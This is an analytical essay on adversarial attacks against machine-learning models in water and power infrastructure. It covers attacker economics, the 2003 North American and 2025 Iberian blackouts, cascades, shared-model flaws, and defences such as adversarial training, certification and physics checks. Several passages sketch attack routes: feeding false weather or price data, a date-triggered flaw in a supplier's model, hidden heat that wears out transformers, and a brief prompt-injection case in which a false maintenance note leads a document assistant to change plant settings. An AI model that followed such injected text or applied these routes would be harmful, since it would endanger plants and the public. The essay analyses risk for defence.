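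Lohn expects attackers to exploit models because they have often exploited other software. The record of spam, phishing and face checks supports this up to stage 4, but gives much less support for the later stages, because attackers seem to exploit few software flaws. Researchers who compared published flaws with records of attacks have estimated the share at only about one in twenty. A flaw is more attractive if many victims share it and an attacker can reach it from outside and automate the attack. Models in today's plants mostly differ from site to site and sit behind other defences, so judging by past attacks, they would be less attractive targets. A model that one vendor supplies to 40 waterworks would be more attractive.

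The timing of future attacks is also hard to predict from history. Ten years after researchers first altered photographs to deceive models, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop of experts from industry, government and universities. The participants found that attacks had so far occurred mostly in research settings, with some evidence of real-world use. They expected more attacks as organisations adopted more models, especially where an attacker could make money or a state could gain a strategic advantage.

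### Why attackers would choose something easier

Apruzzese and colleagues give an economic reason for the slow progress. An attacker with several ways to reach a goal will choose the one that takes the least money and time, and deceiving a model by calculation rarely does. Researchers tend to miss this because they don't measure the money and time that attacks take. Of 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

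Studies usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last. A criminal might well prefer the quicker method, even though it needs more queries. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing rather than on adversarial machine learning.

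*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to network intrusion detectors, where it is stronger still because outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it. The detector's inputs also depend on one another, which rules out many of the changes an attacker might calculate. The same is true of a leak detector in a waterworks. The paper also repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and did not involve a new search.

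An attacker can search systematically for a weakness without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats the process. Gradients make the search more efficient by showing which changes matter most. The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper is therefore more reassuring about gradient-based attacks than about deception in general, since their own cases include attackers who caused models to fail with guesswork.

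Plants can be attacked in obvious ways that are easier than deceiving a model. The attackers in Poland, for example, got in through poorly protected remote access. An attacker who can already send commands to a pump does not need to manipulate a model into sending them, though he might still deceive the plant's detector to gain time.

### When the easier routes close

Hoffman starts from the same premise, that attackers follow the path of least resistance, but argues that if learned defences become good enough to block ordinary methods, attackers will have to attack the models instead. They would then have a reason to break in early to steal the training data or the model, or to tamper with the model while a supplier is still developing it. He presents this as a possible worst case and assumes, without trying to show, that machine learning will make cyber defence much stronger.

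For infrastructure, the reply depends on whether blocking the ordinary routes of attack also blocks attacks on the model. In the following invented example, all costs are per success. Breaking into the plant's network costs an attacker $90,000. Once inside, he can send a harmful command for another $10,000 or deceive the model by falsifying readings for another $310,000. He could also deceive the model from outside for $800,000, by manipulating a weather service it relies on.

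| | Break in and send a command | Break in and deceive the model | Deceive the model from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 400 | 800 |
| After the operator makes breaking in ten times as expensive | 910 | 1,210 | 800 |

Better network security makes the outside route the easiest, so the reply is most convincing for models that take inputs from beyond the plant's own network, such as roadside cameras, weather data, purchased models and suppliers' documents. Better security never makes it worthwhile to break in and then deceive the model, because both inside routes start with the same break-in.

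The outside route must also lead to a physical effect. Manipulating the weather data can move water if the model controls the pumps, but it may achieve nothing, however much the attacker spends, if the model only advises an operator. An operator who gives a model more authority can therefore create a new route for attack.

Prompt injection could change these figures soonest. If an assistant that reads maintenance documents can also change settings, an attacker might only need to write a plausible false correction and get it to the plant. If that cost 50 rather than 800, the attacker would choose it even before the operator improved the network.

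### The comparison with hardware flaws

Lohn compares the weaknesses of models to hardware flaws because both are hard to repair. He expects attackers to exploit these weaknesses, and one way to check that is to see whether they have exploited famous hardware flaws that have been known for years.

Researchers disclosed the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018. To save time, modern processors guess which instructions will come next and carry them out in advance. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. A hostile program can work out secrets it has no permission to read by measuring how quickly it gets certain data back. Between them, the flaws affected most computers then in use, and manufacturers could not remove them from processors they had already sold.

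Despite this, no major criminal campaign is publicly known to have depended on either flaw. This is probably because the attacker first has to run a program on the victim's machine, and once he can do that, he usually has simpler ways to steal a password. Software updates also made the flaws harder to use, though they slowed computers somewhat. The lack of known cases is not conclusive, because reading memory this way leaves few traces and an intelligence service would not announce it.

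If this is a fair precedent, Lohn's comparison weakens his own prediction, because a flaw can be widespread and lasting without attackers using it much. In the risk product from earlier, an unpatchable flaw keeps the probability of successful deception high but doesn't by itself raise the probability of an attempt. The precedent is imperfect, though, because Spectre and Meltdown let an attacker read secrets, while deceiving a model changes its behavior. Someone who wants to disrupt a plant cares mainly about changing the model's behavior.

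A company can also respond more easily to a flaw in a model than to one in a processor. It can't alter the circuits of a processor it has bought, but it can replace a model, or switch it off and return to fixed rules if its staff still know how to work without it. Musser and colleagues note that when an organisation constantly retrains its models, flaws may last only a short time and an attack may fail on the next version. They also warn that retraining can be expensive and can make a model worse at its ordinary work, so some developers will knowingly keep using a vulnerable model.

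Replacing a model may remove one weakness and introduce another. Hoffman cites work in which Tramer and colleagues defeated 13 defences that had appeared effective. A waterworks that retrains its leak detector every month could still make an attacker's preparations outdated before he finishes studying the plant, but it would also give him a monthly chance to poison the training data.

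## How a deceived model could cause large-scale harm

There is no confirmed case of a deceived model causing large-scale harm, so any account of how it could happen has to combine evidence from accidents, simulations, and disasters that had other causes. A single wrong output would have to get past a series of barriers to cause such harm.

| Step towards large-scale harm | What usually stops it |
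|---|---|
| The model gives a wrong output | Checks that reject implausible values |
| A person or program acts on it | An operator who compares it with other information |
| Equipment leaves its safe range | Relays, relief valves, float switches |
| The trouble spreads beyond one site | Spare capacity, automatic disconnection of customers |
| The outage lasts | Spare parts, power stations that can start without outside power |
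| People suffer serious harm | Backup generators, stored water, emergency services |

Suppose six barriers stand between a wrong output and serious harm, and each fails one time in ten, independently of the others. Only one wrong output in a million would cause serious harm. But if a single cause defeats three of the barriers together one time in ten, the figure rises to one in 10,000. Large-scale harm is therefore most plausible when one deception gets past several barriers at once.

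### Operators who lose sight of the grid

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after an alarm program failed by accident. The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls |
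| 14:32 | A neighbouring company calls about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then the backup |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects, at 44 per cent of its rated load |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree, at 88 per cent |
| 15:41 | A third line touches a tree, at 93 per cent |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff that something is wrong |
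| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line, Sammis-Star, disconnects |
| 16:13 | The cascade is over |

The backup server failed because the alarm program moved to it while still stalled. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw every process running, so they thought they had fixed the fault, but the alarms stayed frozen. The company had no alarm to warn that the alarm program had failed.

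A deceived anomaly detector would leave operators in much the same position as those in the 2003 blackout, since they would take the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. In 2003, however, operators were still receiving correct readings and could have found the lost lines by searching through their screens. An attacker using false data injection might corrupt those readings as well.

Neighbouring companies, the regional coordinator and a nuclear plant all telephoned FirstEnergy about the trouble, but its operators discounted the calls because their own system showed nothing wrong. The regional coordinator was supposed to watch over FirstEnergy, but its state estimator lacked data on the outage of one line in another company's area. The estimator produced no usable results until staff entered the outage manually, and by then it was 15:41.

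The operators had almost two hours between the alarm failure and the loss of Sammis-Star. The investigators concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then, 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts eventually affected, would have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for disconnecting demand and did not try to do it by hand.

In the 2003 Northeast blackout, the missing alarms did harm only because power lines were also failing. Trees under FirstEnergy's lines had grown too tall, and the lines sagged into them at loads they should have carried easily. An attacker would have to keep the alarms silent while causing such faults or waiting for them.

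### How one lost line becomes a blackout

A cascade is a failure that spreads because each lost component overloads or trips the next. In a hypothetical example, five identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, share a city's 360-megawatt supply equally, at 72 megawatts each. If one fails, the other four carry 90 megawatts each, which is safe. If a second fails, the remaining three would have to carry 120 megawatts each, so they disconnect too and the city loses power. An operator who sees the first failure can prevent this by cutting demand to 300 megawatts before a second line fails.

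A false estimate of what the lines can carry removes that margin. Suppose an attacker sends no commands to any equipment but feeds a model false weather data showing a cooling wind. The model then puts each line's limit at 110 megawatts, when the real limit is still 100. The operator lets the total rise to 440, or 88 per line, expecting the grid to survive one failure. But after one failure, each remaining line carries 110 megawatts, which is 10 more than its real limit.

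FirstEnergy's line ratings contained an error of this kind, though no attacker or machine learning was involved. The company assumed a wind of 1.9 metres per second when it set the ratings, but the wind in parts of the Akron area that afternoon was between 0 and 0.6. The error shows how a rating can depend on an assumption that nobody checks against the weather, although it did not cause the first three failures, which the investigators blamed on the trees.

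Real cascades are less tidy, because power does not divide equally between lines and a moderately overloaded line may take minutes to sag. They can also be much faster, because protective relays sometimes mistake an overload for a short circuit. A common type measures the ratio of voltage $V$ to current $I$,

$$Z = \frac{V}{I},$$

and disconnects the line when $Z$ falls too low, as it does in a short circuit. Shortly before Sammis-Star disconnected, the voltage at one end was about 91 per cent of normal and the current was 120 per cent of the line's rating. The ratio was therefore $0.91/1.2$, or about three-quarters of its value at normal voltage and full rated current. The line had no short circuit, but its relay responded as if it had one.

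Relays on many lines in Ohio and Michigan reacted in the same way, which sped up the cascade. Within about seven minutes of losing the Sammis-Star line, the region had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations, too fast for any operator to intervene usefully.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the blackout stopped spreading partly because the swings in voltage and current weakened with distance, and dense high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed them. Most of New England separated from the failing area with enough generation to supply its own customers. The relays that widened the blackout also protected equipment by disconnecting generators from the violent swings. Power was back within four days in the affected parts of the United States, but parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

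### One flaw at many sites

Grid operators and water companies can usually cope with trouble at one site. They keep reserves, lend one another crews and bring in spare parts, but these measures depend on most other sites still working. If many sites share a model, its failure could disrupt many of them at once, even if it rarely fails.

Suppose 20 sites each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is

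$$\sum_{k=10}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.01^k \times 0.99^{20-k} \approx 2 \times 10^{-15}.$$

Now suppose all 20 use the same model, and it has a flaw that will disable them all if discovered. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent a year, the chance that ten or more fail together in any year is 1 in 100. The expected number of failures is 0.2 a year in both cases.

| | Independent models | One shared flaw |
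|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 18% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | 2 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 in 100 |

The shared model looks safer if you count the years with a failure, because 99 years in 100 have none. A company that judges suppliers by their records would probably prefer that model.

Neither column is realistic. The tiny probability in the first column is too low for any real industry, because even independent sites share storms, suppliers and staff training. In the second column, a shared flaw disables every site, which seldom happens because pumps and safety equipment differ between sites. If the flaw disables each site with a probability of 50 per cent, the chance of ten or more failures is about 1 in 170. At 30 per cent, it is about 1 in 2,100. Differences between sites therefore reduce the risk a lot, but it stays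 far above what independent failures would produce.

An attacker who reaches many sites through the model supply chain also has to set off the failures at about the same time. If they come weeks apart, other operators can learn of the first failure and switch the model off. A date is therefore a convenient trigger. Even if the failures coincide, they may shut down 20 waterworks for an afternoon without damaging any of them.

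### Many devices changing demand together

An attacker can disturb the grid without access to a power company. Air conditioners, water heaters and car chargers draw a lot of power, and many of them now take instructions over the internet. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated what would happen if somebody took over a large number of these devices and switched them on or off at the same time. They tested five variations of the attack on models of real grids, and the results ranged from local outages to large-scale blackouts.

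In their simulation of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, raising demand by 1 per cent started a cascade that disconnected 263 lines and cut off 86 per cent of the load. They estimated that an attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners to do this. An attacker could also have a financial motive, since a sudden rise in demand forces a grid to buy expensive power from particular companies.

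A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the exercise with a more detailed model of the grid's protection. The most important addition was automatic load shedding. When demand exceeds generation, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. At set frequencies, relays disconnect blocks of customers until supply and demand balance again. If the attacker's devices are spread evenly, disconnecting each block also takes some of them offline.

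Huang and colleagues simulated a large North American grid with more than 5,000 buses and used stronger attacks than the original study. The attacks could split the grid into parts and cause controlled disconnections, but the grid's protection prevented a complete blackout in a wide variety of cases. This shows that a simulation without realistic protection can make the danger look much greater than it is. It does not show that the Polish cascade would have stopped, because the two papers simulated different grids.

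Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah continued the dispute in *MaDIoT 2.0*, which assumes an attacker who knows the grid's condition. Cardenas had also worked on the reply. This attacker switches devices where and when the grid is least stable, rather than everywhere at random times. Shekari and colleagues argue that existing protection may then be insufficient. But the attacker needs something close to an operator's view of the grid, which makes attacking through household devices much less appealing.

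None of these attacks requires machine learning. A deceived model could have the same effect if it schedules many devices. Suppose a company manages 200,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each, and a model starts them when it expects electricity to be cheapest. A false price forecast makes them all start at six in the evening, which adds

$$200{,}000 \times 7 \text{ kW} = 1{,}400 \text{ MW}.$$

The attacker has not taken over any chargers. However, grid operators in continental Europe plan for the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts of generation, and it would take nearly 430,000 such chargers to cause an imbalance that large. If the company starts the chargers at random times over an hour, demand rises by only about 23 megawatts a minute, which ordinary power stations can match. Local lines might still overload where many chargers are close together.

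### Wear that nobody notices

Blackouts without physical damage usually end within days. A months-long blackout would require the loss of many hard-to-replace machines, such as the large transformers that change the voltage between power lines. Buyers often wait two years or more for a new one.

A deceived model could shorten a transformer's life by hiding heat. Engineers use a rule of thumb for older paper insulation in which the life halves for every 6 degrees Celsius of extra temperature:

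$$\text{life} = \text{normal life} \times 2^{-\Delta/6},$$

where $\Delta$ is the excess in degrees. If a model underestimates the temperature at the hottest point by 12 degrees and the operator loads the transformer accordingly, insulation that should have lasted 40 years lasts 10.

Whether anyone loses power then depends on how many transformers fail close together in time. For example, a city might have six transformers and need four at peak demand. Its power company might have one spare, which takes two weeks to install, and have to wait 18 months for new ones.

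| Transformers lost together | Immediate effect at peak | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None | None |
| 3 | A quarter of demand unserved | Full supply |
| 4 | Half of demand unserved | A quarter unserved for about 18 months |

With the fourth failure, the problem lasts a year and a half instead of two weeks. But slow wear is unlikely to make four transformers fail together, because even identical machines have different histories and faults. After ten years of accelerated ageing, they would probably fail months or years apart. The first failure would prompt an investigation, and technicians who routinely test transformer oil for gases might find the overheating well before any transformer fails.

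An attacker who wants simultaneous damage needs a sudden method, such as reconnecting generators out of step, and must defeat the relays designed to prevent it. Hidden stress is more dangerous when combined with another event. For example, transformers that have aged unnoticed for years may fail together in a heatwave, when demand is highest and they all run hot.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

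The blackout that hit all of mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 is the best recent evidence of how little time operators may have. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025) reports that a Spanish government committee ruled out a cyberattack, and The Sun (Malaysia) reports that the chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the findings indicated one.

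ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives a timeline of the collapse. At 12:32:57, generators in Granada supplying 355 megawatts disconnected. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 more a second later. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first large loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

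The cause was excessive voltage, which had never before blacked out a European grid. Many of the generators had been absorbing reactive power, the part of the alternating current that does no useful work but affects voltage. When they disconnected, the voltage rose, which made more generators disconnect to avoid damage. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines. According to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, generators could switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, so the safety margin was at most 5 kilovolts.

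Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It corrects a shortage of generation by disconnecting customers, but this also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. The three losses add up to about 2,000 megawatts, and even the higher press figures of 2,200 to 2,500 megawatts are below the 3,000 that European operators plan for. The protection that Huang and colleagues modelled may well contain a sudden rise in demand from household devices, but a grid can also fail in a way that its protection was not built to handle.

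Spanish operators had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some during earlier swings, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected. They had no time to connect the rest. In a collapse this fast, having an operator check a model's advice offers no protection. The obvious remedy is faster automatic control, but if a company ever used a learned model for that, nobody could review its outputs before they took effect. Fixed rules can also do the job, and ENTSO-E does not recommend using a learned model for it.

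Many renewable generators in Spain also followed the same simple rule, which tied their reactive power to their output rather than to the voltage, so they did not help limit the voltage as it rose. Like the relays in Ohio, these separate devices all responded in the same unhelpful way. The shared-model calculation applies as much to devices that share ordinary settings as to those that share a learned model.

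Restoration began almost at once. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that a line from France restored power to the first substation at 12:43. Operators also started power stations that can start without outside power and built small working grids around them. Power Peak Digest reports that eight of these were running in Spain by 15:30, although some first attempts failed and some lines kept disconnecting. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent of demand.

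This was possible because the equipment was largely intact and the automatic separation had kept power on in the rest of Europe. An attacker who also damaged the starting power stations, or falsified readings while operators were reconnecting the grid, could slow the recovery considerably.

### Deaths and costs

The 2003 blackout cost the United States between 4 and 10 billion dollars, according to estimates the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force collected. Canada's gross domestic product fell 0.7 per cent that August, and the country lost 18.9 million working hours. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City, mostly from illness rather than accidents. They compared deaths during the blackout with the number expected at that time of year, so their figure includes people whose death certificates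 would not mention the blackout.

Long outages do more harm per day than short ones because stored supplies run out. The invented water tank holds 300 cubic metres when the water is 3 metres deep. If the town uses 20 cubic metres an hour and the pump has no power, the tank is empty after 15 hours, about as long as Spain took to restore its transmission grid. A hospital with three days of diesel can get through a one-day outage, but in one longer than three days it depends on deliveries from depots whose pumps also need electricity.

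Natural disasters provide the only real data on long outages, and their death tolls include deaths from the weather itself.

| Event or scenario | Outage | Estimated deaths | Estimated cost | Main assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Up to 4 days | About 90 in New York City | $4–10 billion in the US | Deaths cover one city |
| Texas, February 2021 | Several days in severe cold | 246 by official count; about 700 by one estimate | $80–130 billion | Includes harm from the cold |
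| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Up to 11 months | About 2,975 in six months | Not separated from storm damage | Includes all effects of the hurricane |
| Lloyd's scenario for the US north-east | Some areas for weeks | Higher mortality, no total | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Malware damages at least 50 generators |

The official Texas count comes from the state's health department. The higher count comes from BuzzFeed News, which compared total deaths with the number expected. The cost estimate is from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, and the figure for Puerto Rico is from researchers at George Washington University.

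The last row is a hypothetical attack that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the University of Cambridge published in 2015. It leaves 93 million people without power, and the highest cost is based on more damage and a slower recovery. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technologically possible. The cost figures are therefore estimates of the losses if such an attack succeeded, and they depend mostly on the assumption that malware could wreck 50 generators at once.

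Estimates of deaths from still longer outages differ roughly a thousandfold. Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million people, so 2,975 deaths is about 1 in 1,100. At that rate, about 45,000 people in a population of 50 million would die within six months. William Graham, who chaired a US congressional commission on electromagnetic pulses, told Congress in 2008 that the death of 90 per cent of Americans within a year was in the correct range for a lasting national blackout. In a population of 50 million, that would mean 45 million deaths.

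The higher figure came from a novel that a congressman had cited, and Graham acknowledged that nobody had experienced such a loss. The figure is based on the assumption that food distribution fails across the country and no help arrives. The lower figure probably overstates the effect of the outage alone, because the hurricane also destroyed homes and roads. But it may understate the effect in a much larger region, because Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and repair crews from a mainland that still had power.

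### Whether collapse is a catastrophic risk

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, argues that infrastructure collapse deserves serious concern. It accepts that attacks on infrastructure are hard today, and that even states take months or years over them and often fail. But it argues that AI reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs, so defenders have fewer chances to discover an intrusion. It also argues that operators will respond by relying on AI systems that attackers can corrupt.

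The collapse in Spain gives some support to the point about time, because people could do nothing once it had started. But moving through a network faster does little to shorten the time needed to understand a plant, and it does not make insulation age faster. BlueDot Impact also cites the 250-document backdoor without mentioning that it only made models write gibberish. It also counts a patient who died after ransomware forced a German hospital to turn her away, though prosecutors investigated and concluded that the delay had not caused her death.

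One of its examples, the malware NotPetya, shows that an attack can be very expensive without a cascading failure or a broken generator. NotPetya spread from Ukraine in 2017 and halted the shipping company Maersk, among many others. It erased data on computers rather than wrecking industrial machines, but the usual estimate of the worldwide damage is about 10 billion dollars, the top of the range of estimates for the 2003 blackout.

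Sceptics doubt the argument's step from an outage to social collapse. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, the communication scholar Sean Lawson examined past blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing, and found that people mostly cooperated and that damaged systems recovered sooner than planners had feared. He concluded that scenarios of total breakdown distort policy. The 2003 and 2025 blackouts fit his account. So does the attack on a Polish heat plant, where operators were restoring controllers while the intruders were still in the network.

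Those who expect a higher toll can reasonably object to relying on disaster history because an attacker, unlike a storm, can strike again during restoration or target the few power stations that can start without outside power. Wartime bombing, however, also involved repeated attacks. The main disagreement is over whether an attacker could destroy slow-to-replace equipment at many sites within a short time. Unless that is possible, even a very large blackout would probably resemble those of 2003 and 2025, with deaths in the tens or hundreds. Destruction on that scale could raise the toll to tens of thousands or more, and the estimates are of little help in judging how much more. They also all assume that an outage has already happened, so they don't include the probability that deceiving a model would cause one.

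## Defences and the rules for using machine learning in infrastructure

Operators can strengthen every barrier between a model's wrong output and serious harm. Researchers have worked most on the model, but making it more robust is only one way to make a plant safer, and often not the cheapest.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that make the average loss small on the training data. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the most harmful change he can to each example:

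$$\min_{w} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is the evasion attack from the first section, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. For the linear alarm, the most harmful change can be calculated exactly. It lowers a leak's score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which came to $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. Training can counter this by reducing that sum or by raising the scores of leaks further above the threshold.

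Computing the worst change to an input exactly is usually impractical for a deep network, so the training program searches for it with a few gradient steps and may miss it. The program therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). The finished model may resist every attack its makers tried and still fail against one found by a better search.

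Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary data. For example, it would teach a leak detector to ignore the faint ripple in the pump's current, which an attacker can erase, so the detector would miss some small leaks even when nobody is attacking.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 image classifiers, nearly all of them adversarially trained, with that of ordinary models on unaltered images. On four benchmarks, the classifiers' average accuracy was between 7.7 and 29.5 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model. Part of this gap arises because the best ordinary models use better designs. Among models of exactly the same design, the average gap was 4 to 14 points.

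The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, got 93.6 per cent of unaltered images right, while the best ordinary model got 99.5 per cent. The robust model therefore made nearly 13 times as many errors, 6.4 in 100 instead of 0.5. The CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Plant data may behave differently from photographs. When Li and colleagues hardened a grid detector, its overall accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points. If a detector that checks a tank every 15 minutes lost as much accuracy, and the whole loss were false alarms, its operators would get about two more false alarms a day.

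### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change within $\varepsilon$ alters the model's output for a given input:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

We can calculate a certificate for the linear alarm, for example. A leak scores 1.3, which is 0.3 above the threshold, and a change of $\varepsilon$ in every reading moves the score by at most $10\varepsilon$. No change smaller than $0.3/10 = 0.03$ per reading can therefore silence the alarm. The attack in the first section changed readings by 0.05, so this certificate would have been correct but would not have ruled out that attack.

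During an attack, the operator sees only the altered readings. Suppose they score 0.8, below the alarm threshold of 1.0, so the alarm stays silent. If the attacker can move each reading by 0.05, enough to shift the score by 0.5, the true score could be as high as 1.3. The operator can therefore trust the silence only when the score is below 0.5. Certifying a linear alarm amounts to lowering its threshold, here to 0.5, which causes false alarms whenever normal operation scores between 0.5 and 1.0.

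Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If a small leak scores only 0.7, the alarm wrongly stays silent, and the certificate guarantees only that the alarm would also stay silent after any change of less than 0.03.

To certify a deep network in the same way, engineers need a limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input, called its Lipschitz constant. They can multiply the limits of all the layers, but the result is usually far higher than the network's real limit. Ten layers that each amplify a change by at most 2 give a limit of 1,024. If the real limit is 20, the certificate covers changes only about one-fiftieth as large as it could. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can amplify a change, and train them to leave a wide margin between the scores of the top two answers.

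Other methods need more computation. Exact verification of a common type of network is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. Its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best certified results so far. The table shows them beside the most robust adversarially trained model in Bunzel's comparison. ImageNet is a larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

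| Model and test | Size of change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct despite any tested or possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every value | 93.6% | 75.3%, tested with a standard set of attacks |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | Total length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7%, proved |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | Total length 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8%, proved |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | Total length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2%, proved |
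| LipNeXt, ImageNet | Total length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4%, proved |

The certified model scores higher than the adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, but the two figures cover very different changes to the image. LipNeXt's limit applies to the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a length of 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by only $36/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.65$ brightness steps out of 255, about a twelfth of the 8 steps in the first row.

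Language models are further from any such proof. The attention mechanism they depend on has no fixed limit on how much it can amplify a change, and Brau and colleagues know of no certified attention-based network comparable in size to the older image models. Such a proof wouldn't cover prompt injection anyway, because a false correction in a maintenance note is not a small numerical change.

A robustness certificate covers only input changes up to a set size, which is its main weakness in a plant. An attacker who controls a tank's gauge may want to report 3 metres when the water stands at 4, and a certificate for changes of a few centimetres does not cover that. The certificate becomes useful if something outside the model limits how far false readings can differ from true ones.

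### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Researchers have repeatedly proposed a defence, shown that it stops known attacks and then seen others break it with stronger or merely better-tuned ones. One reason is that an attack designed for the undefended model takes no account of the defence. If $g$ is the defence's measure of how suspicious an input looks, and it rejects anything above $\tau$, an adaptive attacker solves a different problem:

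$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta) \le \tau.$$

Suppose a waterworks adds a filter that rejects any gauge whose reading never changes. In a test with 100 false signals that stay constant, the filter catches all 100. An attacker who knows about the filter adds a little noise to his false signals, and the filter catches none of them. The 100 per cent detection rate therefore applies only to attackers who do not adapt to the filter.

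An adaptive test can also exaggerate the danger, because it usually assumes that the attacker knows the whole defence. A plant's filter is harder to study than a published one. But an intruder who has spent months in the network may have read the filter's settings, so the adaptive result is the safer basis for design.

### Checking readings against physics

A check based on physics doesn't need a trained model. Water entering a tank must either leave it or raise the level. For a tank with floor area $A$ and level $h$,

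$$A \,\frac{dh}{dt} = Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}}.$$

If 10 litres a minute flow into a tank and 8 flow out, the tank gains 2 litres a minute. In a small tank with a floor of 1 square metre, the level rises by 2 millimetres a minute, or 6 centimetres in half an hour. If the two flow readings are right and the tank isn't leaking, a level gauge that shows no change over that half hour is wrong.

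The check shows that the three readings disagree, but not which one is wrong. A leak of 2 litres a minute would also keep the level flat, and the operator would want to know about that too.

Small discrepancies can go unnoticed in a large tank. The town's tank has a floor of 100 square metres, so the same flows raise its level by only 1.2 millimetres an hour. A gauge with an error of 1 centimetre would take about eight hours to show the difference.

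An attacker who controls all three readings can defeat the check, like the residual test in the power grid, by making his false values agree. For example, he can report 10 litres in, 10 litres out and a flat level while the tank fills. The true inflow is 10 litres, so he needs to falsify only the outflow and the level. If he controls only the level gauge, he can change its reading only within the tolerance for measurement error.

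More equations help if they involve readings the attacker doesn't control. For instance, the pump's electricity meter shows roughly how hard the pump is working. If the meter sends its data over a separate line, the attacker has to falsify that data too or keep his other false readings consistent with it.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* describes a program that derived such rules from records of the SWaT water-treatment testbed in normal operation. Some rules were tank balances, and others linked a pump's state to the flow beyond it. Five rules flagged 12 of 35 recorded attacks. After these rules missed a ten-hour attack, the researchers chose looser settings, which produced nine rules that flagged 20 attacks. Because the settings were chosen after that miss, the higher figure may be optimistic for a new plant.

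A physical check can protect only what the plant measures. The WADI testbed lacks meters on some of its consumers' pipes, and there the program found no reliable tank balance and its rules flagged only 3 of 14 attacks. On a testbed built around a boiler and steam turbine, it found almost nothing to use.

With nine rules, 0.36 per cent of normal records on SWaT also broke at least one. At one record every five seconds, a live system that reacted to every violation would raise about 62 false alarms a day, which is too many. The rules are better suited to deciding whether a whole batch of records is fit for training.

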